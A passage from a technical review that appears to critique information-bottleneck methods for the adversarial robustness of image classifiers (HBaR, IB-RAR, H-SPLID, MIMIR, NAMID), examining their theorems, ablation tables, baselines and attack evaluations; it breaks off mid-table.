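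The four-point example from the discussion of kernels shows the difference. The pair-keeping code has an HSIC of 0.25. A function that equals 0.71 on one pair and −0.71 on the other has a norm of 1 in the kernel's function space. Applying it to both the inputs and the codes gives a covariance of 0.5, which is twice HSIC and equal to √HSIC.

Taking the square root would fix this error, but not the treatment of universal kernels. A universal kernel, such as the Gaussian, has a function space that can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Wang and colleagues treat the rescaled space as identical to the set of all continuous functions with the same maximum. But the covariance limit holds only for functions with a limited norm, and a function that varies rapidly can have a very large norm even if its values stay between −1 and 1. Greenfeld and Shalit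 use constants that limit the norm, whereas HBaR's constants limit only the maximum.

Both theorems fail when the input x is a single standard Gaussian number, the code and the output are both the fast wave sin(10x), and both kernels have a width of 1.

| Quantity | Limit from the theorem, all constants 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 |
| Average change in output per unit of a very small perturbation (R = 5) | 0.000003 | 6.4 |

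HSIC is almost zero here because the wave repeats too quickly for the kernels to detect any pattern. Choosing other constants would not make the theorems true, because a faster wave lowers HSIC further without changing the constants.

Theorem 2 has a further gap. Stein's identity gives the average slope, in which rises and falls cancel, but the proof replaces it with the average absolute slope. For the wave, the average slope is practically zero, while the average absolute slope is 6.4.

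A correct version of Theorem 1 would multiply √HSIC by the norms of h and g. Those norms are large for networks that vary rapidly, so HSIC can limit the output's variation only in a network already known to be smooth, and smoothness is most of what robustness requires.

Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a revised form of Theorem 2 in *H-SPLID*, a successor to HBaR that shares two of its authors. The new version covers any number of classes, lets the perturbation depend on the image and uses the norm without squaring it. The proof no longer treats the kernel space itself as identical to the other set of functions. It equates that set with the kernel space's closure, which adds every function that the space's members can approximate. But the constants still limit the functions' maxima rather than their norms, so a fast enough wave exceeds this bound too. The new bound includes the encoder's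 steepest slope, which rises with the speed of the wave, but the true change grows faster than the bound.

Miklautz and colleagues also cite HBaR as earlier work that used normalised HSIC, which is consistent with the size of HBaR's reported values. HBaR's two theorems are about plain HSIC, so they don't directly apply to the quantity that training reduces.

### What each term contributes

The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and removed parts of the loss in turn. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255, and the HSIC values are for the last hidden layer.

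| Loss | HSIC with input | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Cross-entropy and input penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Cross-entropy and label reward | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| Both HSIC terms, no cross-entropy | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30% | 8.58% |
| Full HBaR loss | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

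With the input penalty but no label reward, the network collapsed to a constant code and its predictions were no better than chance. With the label reward alone, the code depended heavily on the image and was even less robust than the code learned with plain cross-entropy. Only the full loss raised robust accuracy clearly above the 10% expected from chance, and it did so without lowering clean accuracy.

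The network trained with cross-entropy alone had a lower input HSIC than the robust one, so a low value does not predict robustness. The ratio of label HSIC to input HSIC doesn't predict it either. The ratio is 1.38 for cross-entropy alone and 1.37 for HBaR, yet their robust accuracies differ by 26 points. HBaR acts on all layers, so the relevant difference may lie in earlier layers, for which the ablation gives no values.

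The 34.85% is also the best result from ten values of λ_x, and raising λ_x from 0.006 to 0.007 cut it to 15.80%. Wang and colleagues call the robustness gained without adversarial training modest, and testing with PGD alone can't establish that this robustness is real.

On MNIST, HBaR's full loss lowered input HSIC from 45.29 to 15.68, whereas on CIFAR-10 it raised input HSIC. The MNIST network's robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3 rose from 0.00% to 8.33%. This was still below the 10.00% scored by the collapsed network in the same ablation, which ignores its input and so gives the same answer whatever the perturbation.

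### Gains on top of adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also added HBaR to three kinds of adversarial training. The table gives average robust accuracy over five runs under AutoAttack, without and with HBaR. The attack budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 86.62% → 91.57% | 89.66% → 89.99% | 88.36% → 89.99% |
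| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.42% → 44.46% | 49.38% → 49.43% | 47.97% → 48.21% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.25% → 47.60% | 52.71% → 53.53% | 45.48% → 46.99% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 20.91% → 21.61% | 26.91% → 27.46% | 25.09% → 25.21% |

Every change is positive, but the average gain over the nine CIFAR comparisons is only 0.6 points. Most of the gains are larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below 0.2 points. The exceptions are the gains of 0.05 points with TRADES on ResNet-18 and 0.12 points with MART on CIFAR-100.

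Adding HBaR to PGD training raised clean accuracy the most, by 3.93 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.28 on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet. Adding it to TRADES never changed clean accuracy by more than 0.3 points. A likely reason is that plain PGD training uses only attacked images, so HBaR's terms provide the network's only training on clean ones, including a reward for matching their labels. TRADES already trains on clean images. If so, part of the benefit to PGD training comes from the added clean images and has little to do with compression. Adding an ordinary clean-image loss to PGD training, as a control, would test this.

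Removing one HSIC term at a time gives opposite results on the two datasets. For TRADES on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, either term alone does worse under AutoAttack than no penalty at all:

| HSIC terms | CIFAR-10, WideResNet, TRADES | MNIST, LeNet, PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71% | 86.62% |
| Input penalty only | 45.33% | 90.95% |
| Label reward only | 51.50% | 88.21% |
| Both | 53.53% | 91.57% |

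On MNIST, the input penalty alone accounts for most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, it reduces performance by more than seven points when used alone, so HBaR gains only if the label reward more than makes up for that loss. The caption for the MNIST ablation names TRADES, but the weights and the results with both terms match the run with PGD training.

### IB-RAR: fewer layers and fewer channels

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, start from the same form of loss, again with HSIC in place of mutual information, but change where it applies. To find out which layers matter, they trained a separate network for each part of VGG16, a convolutional network with two hidden fully connected layers at the end, and applied the HSIC terms only to that part. They call a layer robust if its network does clearly better under PGD than one trained with cross-entropy alone. The results below are for CIFAR-10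 without adversarial training, under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Layers with HSIC terms | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of convolutional blocks 1 to 4 | 89.32–90.53% | 0.01–0.05% |
| Convolutional block 5 | 89.58% | 8.25% |
| First fully connected layer | 91.04% | 9.85% |
| Second fully connected layer | 90.97% | 3.27% |
| All layers | 91.96% | 25.61% |
| Block 5 and both fully connected layers | 90.97% | 35.86% |

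Late layers may be better targets because early ones have to pass on image detail that later layers use to recognise the class. Training uses no adversarial inputs, but Xu and colleagues choose which layers to penalise by accuracy under PGD, the same attack used for their headline result.

IB-RAR also removes channels from the last convolutional layer. Each channel is a feature map that records where in the image a particular pattern appears. The method computes the HSIC between each channel and the labels, then sets the lowest-scoring 5% of channels (about 26 of the 512 in VGG16) to zero. This is meant to remove adversarial noise along with features that have little to do with the class.

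| Training on CIFAR-10 | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and channel removal | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| HSIC terms | 12.39% | 3.85% |
| HSIC terms and channel removal | 35.86% | 5.37% |

Removing channels nearly triples robust accuracy on VGG16 but adds only 1.5 points on ResNet-18. If uninformative channels were a general route for adversarial noise, removing them should help ResNet-18 more. On VGG16, a PGD attack that maximised the whole IB-RAR loss, including its HSIC terms, reduced robust accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%.

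The ResNet-18 result without channel removal is the closest thing to an independent replication of HBaR, because the loss has the same form. It gives 3.85% under ten-step PGD, where Wang and colleagues reported 34.85% under 20 steps. The two groups used different penalty weights and training schedules (60 epochs against 300), so the gap doesn't refute HBaR's figure, but it suggests that the robustness depends heavily on tuning.

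Xu and colleagues also computed the HSIC terms on attacked images during adversarial training, which is a more direct way to limit dependence on x+δ. Accuracy under PGD rose or stayed about the same, but accuracy under the other attacks fell. They attribute this to the penalty removing information specific to the PGD examples used in training. They give no numbers for this test, and for their main results they compute the terms on clean images, as HBaR does.

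Combined with adversarial training, IB-RAR improved robust accuracy by an average of 2.66 points over five attacks. AutoAttack was not one of them, and at least one of the five hardly worked on ResNet-18: the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy from 75.05% to only 74.09%. The largest gains were on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, where the baselines were weak. HBaR's experiments include the same dataset, architecture and kind of attack:

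| Training | IB-RAR's baseline | With IB-RAR | HBaR's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 9.74% | 16.60% | 26.05% |
| TRADES | 10.44% | 19.18% | 31.32% |
| MART | 12.30% | 23.44% | 29.17% |

All figures are for ten-step PGD at 8/255. Even with IB-RAR, the networks did worse than those Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty. The gains may therefore come from helping badly trained networks to learn.

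An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, supports the same conclusion. A VGG16 trained with MART kept returning to an accuracy of 19.587%, which is the share of the digit 1 in the test set, so it was probably classifying every image as a 1. Using the IB-RAR loss for only the first epoch solved the problem. Xu and colleagues note that changing the learning rate or batch size could also solve it.

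### HBaR against weight decay

Miklautz and colleagues retrained HBaR as a baseline for their own method, H-SPLID. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean images only to distinguish bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras in photographs from the COCO dataset. The other baselines included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights with no information term. The attacks below cover the whole image at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

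| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.1% | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| Weight decay | 94.3% | 40.7% | 29.3% |
| HBaR | 97.1% | 41.9% | 25.2% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 58.9% | 48.8% |

HBaR's advantage over plain cross-entropy shrinks from 7.7 points under PGD to 4.3 under AutoAttack. Weight decay does better than HBaR under AutoAttack, though it lowers clean accuracy more. With four equally common classes, guessing would score 25%, about the same as HBaR. The AutoAttack figures may still be too high, because Miklautz and colleagues used the version meant for randomised defences, which leaves out FAB and Square Attack.

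H-SPLID does much better with HSIC terms of its own. It splits the code into a salient part, which the classifier uses, and a non-salient part, which it ignores. One HSIC term penalises dependence between the image and the salient part, and another penalises dependence between the label and the non-salient part. A clustering loss pulls the salient codes of each class towards their centre and all the non-salient codes towards a common centre. After each epoch, the method reassigns the coordinates of the code, making salient those that vary little within classes but a lot between them.

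In a simple test, the network had to classify the left digit in an image of two digits while an attacker changed the right one without limit. Accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76% with plain cross-entropy, but only from 97.14% to 87.46% with H-SPLID, although the training data did not mark which half of the image was relevant.

A separate ablation on the COCO images measures how much of this comes from the HSIC terms. Under PGD at 2/255, robust accuracy was 35.29% with cross-entropy alone, 45.87% with the HSIC terms added, 44.12% with the clustering loss added and 58.44% with both. The HSIC terms alone gave a little under half of the full gain, about as much as the clustering loss, which does not measure dependence on the input.

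## Penalising the code during adversarial pre-training

HBaR and IB-RAR apply their penalties while a classifier is trained on labelled images. MIMIR applies its penalty earlier, during pre-training, when an autoencoder learns to rebuild images without labels. The name is short for masked image modelling for mutual information-based adversarial robustness. Xu, Yu and colleagues posted the first version in December 2023 and later published the method at the NDSS Symposium, a computer security conference. The results below come from a revised version that also compares MIMIR with defences from 2024.

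MIMIR is designed for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so they usually need more training data. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns more from the same images by filling in the missing patches after most have been hidden. MIMIR adds an attack and an information penalty to this task.

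### One training step

The pre-training loss is

loss = [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of MSE( D(E(x+δ)), x ) ] + λ · Î(x+δ; z)

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, z is the encoder's output and MSE is the mean squared error. One update works as follows:

1. Cut each image in the batch into patches and hide a random 75% of them.
2. Perturb the visible patches with one PGD step that increases the reconstruction error.
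3. Pass the perturbed patches through the encoder to get z.
4. Rebuild the image from z with the decoder and measure the squared error against the clean original.
5. Estimate the dependence between x+δ and z across the batch with HSIC, multiply it by λ and add it to the error.
6. Update the encoder and decoder together to lower the sum.

After 800 epochs (passes through the training set), Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, attach a new classification layer to the encoder and fine-tune the whole network with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning takes 100 epochs of ten-step PGD at 8/255.

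The fine-tuning loss has no information term, so any benefit of the penalty has to last through 100 epochs of training without it. The learning rates help to preserve what the encoder learned. They are multiplied by 0.65 for each block further from the output, so the first of 12 blocks learns at roughly 0.6% of the classification layer's rate. But Xu and colleagues plot HSIC only for pre-training, so their curves do not establish that the finished classifier's code depends less on its input.

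On CIFAR-10, the code is 32 times as large as the visible input, although Xu and colleagues describe the connection between encoder and decoder as a bottleneck that filters out the perturbation. The patches are 2 × 2 pixels, and 64 of the 256 stay visible, with 768 colour values between them. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, turns each patch into 384 numbers, which gives a code of 24,576 numbers. On ImageNet, each 16 × 16 patch has 768 colour values, so the same network halves the size of the input. The CIFAR-10 code is therefore large enough to hold the perturbation, and only the training loss discourages the network from keeping it.

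### One attack step and a clean target

A one-step attack takes about a tenth of the computation of a ten-step attack, and it worked slightly better when Xu and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with ViT-T, a smaller transformer. They fine-tuned every network for 50 epochs.

| Pre-training of ViT-T | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, no attack | 69.02% | 42.31% |
| Masked, ten-step attack | 73.96% | 45.77% |
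| Masked, one-step attack | 74.69% | 46.28% |
| Masked, one-step attack and penalty (MIMIR) | 76.30% | 47.60% |

The single step is larger than the budget, so it can move a colour value from the original to the edge of the budget. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks help by making reconstruction harder, which teaches the encoder better features. The ten-step result fits this explanation poorly, since ten steps normally find a more damaging perturbation than one. There may be an optimum difficulty, or the gain may come from the variety that perturbations add to the training images.

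A weak attack is also less risky in pre-training than in the final stage, because the autoencoder does not classify anything yet and fine-tuning can still train the classifier against stronger attacks.

The target determines what the network learns from the perturbed input. Suppose a colour value is 100 and the attack raises it to 108. With the clean image as the target, copying the 108 gives a squared error of 64, so the network has to use the surrounding patches to work out that the value should be 100. If the target were the attacked image, copying would give zero error, and the network would learn to preserve perturbations. The attack can also mislead the network about the hidden patches, where its predictions may be off by much more than 8.

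A clean target can be useful without any information penalty. *Beyond Pretrained Features*, a 2023 paper on defending masked-image models, replaces the usual task of filling in masked regions with denoising. Its networks reconstructed even severely noisy images surprisingly well. MIMIR's clean target also trains the encoder to remove perturbations, so tests of the penalty need a baseline with the same attack and target but no penalty.

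### Results after fine-tuning

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues compared MIMIR with training from scratch for six adversarial training methods. Fast AT is a one-step version of adversarial training. Generalist trains separately for clean and robust accuracy and then combines the results, and DBAT adds dummy classes to the classifier. All results are for ViT-S under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Adversarial training method | From scratch: clean | From scratch: AutoAttack | After MIMIR: clean | After MIMIR: AutoAttack |
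|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.36% | 26.17% | 88.11% | 53.18% |
| Fast AT | 76.81% | 21.41% | 87.22% | 35.89% |
| TRADES | 74.96% | 24.90% | 88.19% | 51.70% |
| MART | 72.42% | 23.45% | 80.55% | 39.92% |
| Generalist | 60.88% | 11.20% | 88.81% | 33.67% |
| DBAT | 68.32% | 5.25% | 88.56% | 24.59% |

MIMIR pre-training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 14 to 27 points for every fine-tuning method. After the same pre-training, PGD and DBAT fine-tuning still differed by more than 28 points. With DBAT, accuracy after MIMIR was 41.08% under the PGD attack but only 24.59% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

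On ImageNet, the main comparison is with a 2023 recipe by Singh, Croce and Hein, which also fine-tunes a pre-trained network. Both methods used 300 epochs of fine-tuning with two steps of APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack at 4/255. With MIMIR, ViT-B reached 76.32% clean and 54.28% robust accuracy, against 74.10% and 50.30% with the earlier recipe. ViT-S, which has about a quarter as many weights, reached 71.00% and 46.10%, against 69.22% and 44.04%. MIMIR's ViT-B was already ahead after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, with 51.92% robust accuracy.

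The advantage nearly disappears with other architectures. The table gives AutoAttack results on ImageNet at 4/255. ConvStem replaces the transformer's patch layer with convolutions, and the stems in these results had no MIMIR pre-training.

| Network | Earlier result | MIMIR | Fine-tuning epochs, earlier and MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 48.08% | 48.44% | 300 and 300 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 54.66% | 54.04% | 250 and 300 |
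| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 48.76% | 300 and 300 |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 55.90% | 300 and 150 |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.68% | 300 and 100 |

Pre-training the ConvStem as well raised ViT-B to 55.08% but lowered ViT-S to 48.09%. For the two Swin networks, MIMIR's main benefit was reaching about the same accuracy with half or a third of the fine-tuning epochs.

Xu and colleagues also tested their plain ViT models on threats outside the training budget. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, which limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, ViT-B scored 56.72%, against 52.12% for the earlier recipe. On ImageNet-C, a set of images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, it scored 57.07% against 53.69%. Generally better features could produce both gains, even if the network had no special ability to discard adversarial perturbations.

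### How much the penalty adds

Most of the robust accuracy gained on CIFAR-10 over training from scratch came without the penalty. With plain masked pre-training, which uses neither an attack nor a penalty, ViT-S reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 50.49% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy rose by 24.32 points, compared with 27.01 for MIMIR with PGD training. The attack and penalty together added the remaining 2.69 points.

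The same comparison on six networks gives an average gain of 3.37 points under AutoAttack. ConViT is a vision transformer with a mild built-in preference for nearby patches, and T, S and B denote increasing model sizes.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Plain masked pre-training | MIMIR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 44.27% | 52.96% | 8.69 |
| ViT-S | 50.49% | 53.18% | 2.69 |
| ViT-B | 52.42% | 54.55% | 2.13 |
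| ConViT-T | 41.12% | 45.04% | 3.92 |
| ConViT-S | 51.13% | 52.54% | 1.41 |
| ConViT-B | 54.25% | 55.64% | 1.39 |

The ViT-T result is an outlier. ViT-T is the smallest plain transformer, yet it almost matches ViT-S under AutoAttack and beats it under 20-step PGD, 57.51% to 56.63%. In a separate test of learning rates, MIMIR's ViT-T reached at most 50.40% under ten-step PGD after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The higher result came after twice as many epochs, which might explain the difference. Without ViT-T, the average gain is only 2.31 points.

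Isolating the penalty's effect requires comparing MIMIR with masked pre-training that uses the same attack. In the 50-epoch ViT-T test, adding the attack raised robust accuracy by 3.97 points, and adding the penalty raised it another 1.32. If the same proportions held for ViT-S, the penalty would account for about 0.7 points of the 2.69-point gain.

The ViT-T test also used a poor learning rate. Xu and colleagues kept MAE's default of 0.0005 and acknowledged that it lowers performance on CIFAR-10. Raising it to 0.05 increased MIMIR's clean accuracy from 76.30% to 85.12% and its accuracy under PGD from 47.60% to 50.30%. The 2.70-point gain under PGD is twice the apparent effect of the penalty. The baseline without the penalty might have improved by more or less than MIMIR did.

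The second test uses ImageNet and AutoAttack at 4/255. All networks are ViT-S, and all except the one in the last row were fine-tuned for 100 epochs.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One-step PGD | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Ordinary training on clean images | One-step PGD | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| Masked | One-step PGD | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| Masked, with attack | One-step PGD | 68.24% | 19.32% |
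| MIMIR | One-step PGD | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| Masked, with attack | Two-step PGD | 69.96% | 36.90% |
| MIMIR | Two-step PGD | 70.78% | 38.16% |
| MIMIR | Two-step APGD | 68.78% | 42.86% |
| MIMIR | Two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00% | 46.10% |

With one-step fine-tuning, MIMIR has an apparent 17.90-point advantage over the same pre-training without the penalty, but that baseline had suffered catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training. The network learns to distort its loss around each training image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless perturbation, while other perturbations within the budget still fool it. Its accuracy stays high against the training attack but falls under a multi-step attack.

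Two-step fine-tuning prevented the failure in this case, because the second gradient corrects the direction of the first. The relevant comparison is therefore 38.16% with the penalty against 36.90% without it, a difference of 1.26 points, or 63 of the 5,000 test images. Clean accuracy rose by 0.82 points.

The one-step results also do not establish that the penalty prevents catastrophic overfitting, because plain masked pre-training avoided it with neither an attack nor a penalty. Whether a run fails can depend on chance, so testing the penalty's effect would require repeated runs with each kind of pre-training.

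A difference of 1.26 points is probably larger than the random variation between runs. When Xu and colleagues trained a MIMIR ViT-S three times on each dataset, the standard deviation under PGD was 0.08 points on ImageNet and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ablations, so the variation without the penalty is unknown.

The ImageNet ablation has no run that combines plain masked pre-training with two-step fine-tuning, which is the run needed to isolate the effect of the attack. For MIMIR, the second fine-tuning step added 0.94 points. If it added as much to plain masked pre-training, that network would reach about 36.6%, and the attack in pre-training would add only 0.3 points. By this rough estimate, the penalty contributes more on ImageNet than the attack does, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result.

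Changes to fine-tuning had larger effects. Switching from PGD to APGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.70 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.00 points. Extending fine-tuning to 300 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy by another 3.24 points and restored the clean accuracy.

### Forgetting the perturbation or learning better features

The penalty raised clean and robust accuracy in both ablations. One way to separate the two is to measure the share of correctly classified clean images that stay correct under attack.

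| Ablation | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, CIFAR-10, PGD | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| ViT-S, ImageNet, AutoAttack | 52.7% | 53.9% |

These shares, robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, rise by 0.4 and 1.2 points, so much of the robust gain comes from classifying more clean images correctly. If the penalty mainly removed the perturbation from the code, the shares would probably have risen more.

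The penalty could instead improve the features that masked pre-training learns. *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses the information bottleneck to explain masked autoencoders in general, and argues that they perform better when the code has the right balance of relevant and irrelevant information. If so, a compression term can help even when there is no attacker. The paper does not test MIMIR, but its argument could explain the higher clean accuracy without relying on the faulty bounds and the independence assumption behind MIMIR's own justification.

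Repeating the ablation without the attack would help decide between the explanations. If the penalty improved plain masked pre-training just as much, its benefit could not come from removing adversarial perturbations during pre-training.

### Generated images and weak baselines

Xu and colleagues add images from a diffusion model to their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For CIFAR-10 they add five million, 100 times the size of its training set. They describe this as part of their general setup, which suggests that the baselines had the same images, but they don't confirm this for each method or say whether they used the images in pre-training, fine-tuning or both. If only MIMIR's runs included them, some of the gain over training from scratch would come from extra data. The ImageNet experiments used no generated images, so this doubt doesn't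 affect them.

Training from scratch lasted 300 epochs, while MIMIR had 800 epochs of pre-training and 100 of fine-tuning. Despite the extra epochs, MIMIR takes less time overall because each pre-training epoch takes so little compute. Plain masked pre-training followed the same schedule as MIMIR, which makes it a fairer baseline than training from scratch.

The networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also weak, with results such as 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues conclude from such results that traditional adversarial training is not applicable to vision transformers. But Wu and colleagues trained a much larger vision transformer that reached high robust accuracy without MIMIR's penalty, though it differs in too many ways for a direct comparison.

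Settings unrelated to the penalty can change robust accuracy by 20 points or more. Using 8 × 8 patches instead of 2 × 2 lowered the accuracy of MIMIR's ViT-S on CIFAR-10 from 56.63% to 34.60% under PGD. For CaiT-S36, a deeper transformer, changing the dropout settings and layer-wise learning rates raised robust accuracy from 35.60% to 56.78% at 2/255. Such settings can hide an effect as small as the penalty's unless they are the same, or equally well tuned, on both sides of a comparison.

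### Computing cost

Each pre-training epoch is fast because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches and the attack takes one step. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10, a pre-training epoch takes about 18 seconds on four GPUs, compared with 149 seconds for an epoch of ten-step adversarial training.

The table compares total times in hours. The fine-tuning column is an estimate, equal to a third of the time for 300 epochs of ten-step training.

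| Network and dataset | Ten-step training from scratch, 300 epochs | MIMIR pre-training, 800 epochs | Fine-tuning, 100 epochs | MIMIR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 30.1 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| ConViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| ViT-S, Tiny-ImageNet | 25.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 17.4 |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 85.2 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 55.5 |

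MIMIR saves between 23% and 40% of the time here. Most of the saving comes from masked pre-training, since plain MAE takes slightly less time than MIMIR.

On ImageNet, MIMIR's pre-training takes 61 hours for ViT-S and 113 for ViT-B, while 300 epochs of ten-step adversarial training take 188 and 451. However, few ImageNet recipes use ten steps. Fast AT, which uses one step, takes 46 hours for ViT-S and 113 for ViT-B over 300 epochs, so MIMIR's pre-training alone takes at least as long as a complete run of one-step training. One pre-trained encoder can be used for several fine-tuning runs, so anyone who needs more than one model can pre-train just once.

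### Limits of the method

MIMIR depends on adversarial fine-tuning. Pre-training uses no labels, so it cannot place the boundaries between classes, and the final model has the weaknesses of whatever adversarial training follows. Xu and colleagues found that five or ten epochs of fine-tuning gave results similar to 100 epochs, and they attribute most of the final performance to pre-training. But even a short adversarial fine-tuning run trains the network directly against attacks. Freezing the encoder and training only the classification layer on clean images would be a better test of how robust the encoder is after pre-training.

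A plain vision transformer can skip hidden patches because it accepts sequences of any length, but other architectures need modifications. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, requires a complete grid of pixels, so Xu and colleagues used sparse convolution, which computes outputs only where patches are visible. This is less efficient than dropping the patches, and the gain was only 0.16 points under AutoAttack. Swin, a transformer that processes patches within local windows, needed a scheme for grouping visible patches.

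No other research group seems to have published a comparison of MIMIR retrained with and without its penalty. RobustBench lists the Swin-L model, but it evaluates only the finished classifier, so its results can't separate the penalty's effect from that of masked pre-training or fine-tuning. The ablations by Xu and colleagues cover only ViT-T and ViT-S, so the penalty's effect on the larger networks that produced their best results is unknown.

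## Penalising only part of the information

Penalising all the information that the code holds about the input also removes information the classifier needs, which is why HBaR collapsed without its label reward. Several methods try to keep more of the needed information by penalising either only information about the perturbation or only information beyond the class label. InfoAT, a form of adversarial training, instead gives more weight to images whose codes are thought to hold too much information.

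### Separate estimates for image and perturbation

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues present a defence called NAMID, which uses the classifier's raw output scores as the code. NAMID raises an estimate of the information the scores carry about the clean image (natural information) and lowers an estimate of the information they carry about the perturbation (adversarial information). It assumes that these two quantities add up to roughly the total information the scores carry about the adversarial image, which may not hold when the attacker computes the perturbation from the clean image.

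Each estimate comes from its own neural network, Î_n for natural and Î_a for adversarial information. Each network works like MINE's critic, but compares the output with features of small patches instead of the whole image. Zhou and colleagues first trained one network on clean images and the other on attacked ones. The estimates then differed only slightly between clean and attacked images, so they changed the objectives:

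natural estimator: maximise Î_n(clean) − Î_n(attacked)

adversarial estimator: maximise Î_a(attacked) − Î_a(clean)

Training takes three steps:

1. Take a ResNet-18 that has already had adversarial training, and select the images it classifies correctly when clean but wrongly when attacked.
2. Train both estimators on these images and the network's scores for them, then freeze the estimators.
3. Train the final classifier on PGD attacks, adding the information terms for images where the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

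The final classifier's loss is

loss = adversarial training loss + 5 · [ M_n + M_a + 0.1 · (Î_a − Î_n) ]

M_n and M_a measure how much each estimator's output differs between the clean and attacked versions of an image. The last bracket contains the estimates for the attacked image, so reducing the loss lowers adversarial information and raises natural information.

The new objectives make the estimates hard to interpret as information. The difference between two lower bounds like MINE's is not a bound on anything. Both estimators learn to separate clean cases from attacked ones, so their outputs are closer to an attack detector's scores than to amounts in bits. Freezing the estimators avoids the alternating updates that MINE and CLUB need, but they were trained on an earlier network's outputs, so their estimates may become less accurate as the final classifier changes.

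Zhou and colleagues added NAMID to three kinds of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, without and with NAMID.

| Adversarial training | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.38% → 44.79% | 39.01% → 39.26% |
| TRADES | 46.29% → 47.53% | 42.71% → 43.39% |
| MART | 50.23% → 51.69% | 43.96% → 44.42% |

This narrower penalty changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every case. But the average gain falls from 1.70 points under PGD to 0.46 under AutoAttack, which is about the size of the variation reported for each result (0.5 to 0.8 points). The paper's headline gain of 5.69% against PGD is relative and corresponds to 2.41 points. The baselines were also weak. In HBaR's experiments, TRADES alone reached 49.38% under AutoAttack with the same architecture and budget, six points more than TRADES with NAMID reached here.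 Zhou and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

They also tried maximising the total information between attacked images and the scores, an approach based on Zhu and colleagues' work. This lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.01% to 36.05%, which supports their view that raising all the information can also strengthen the perturbation's influence.

### From Pinsker's inequality to adversarial risk

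In *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) penalise I(δ;ŷ), the mutual information between the perturbation δ and the prediction ŷ. Their networks recognise objects in point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce. An attacker can perturb a point cloud by adding, removing or shifting points.

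Their justification starts with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between two distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Averaged over perturbations, with information in nats, it gives

E[ TV( P(ŷ|δ), P(ŷ) ) ] ≤ √( I(δ;ŷ) / 2 )

This step is correct. The paper then claims that the same distance limits how much an attack increases the error rate, so lowering I(δ;ŷ) lowers the adversarial risk. But P(ŷ) is the distribution of predictions averaged over attacks, not the distribution on clean inputs. The inequality therefore compares one attack with the average attack. It also ignores the true labels, which determine whether a prediction is an error.

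Two examples with two equally common classes show the consequences. In both, the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

| Attack | I(δ;ŷ) | Claimed limit on added error | True added error |
|---|---|---|---|
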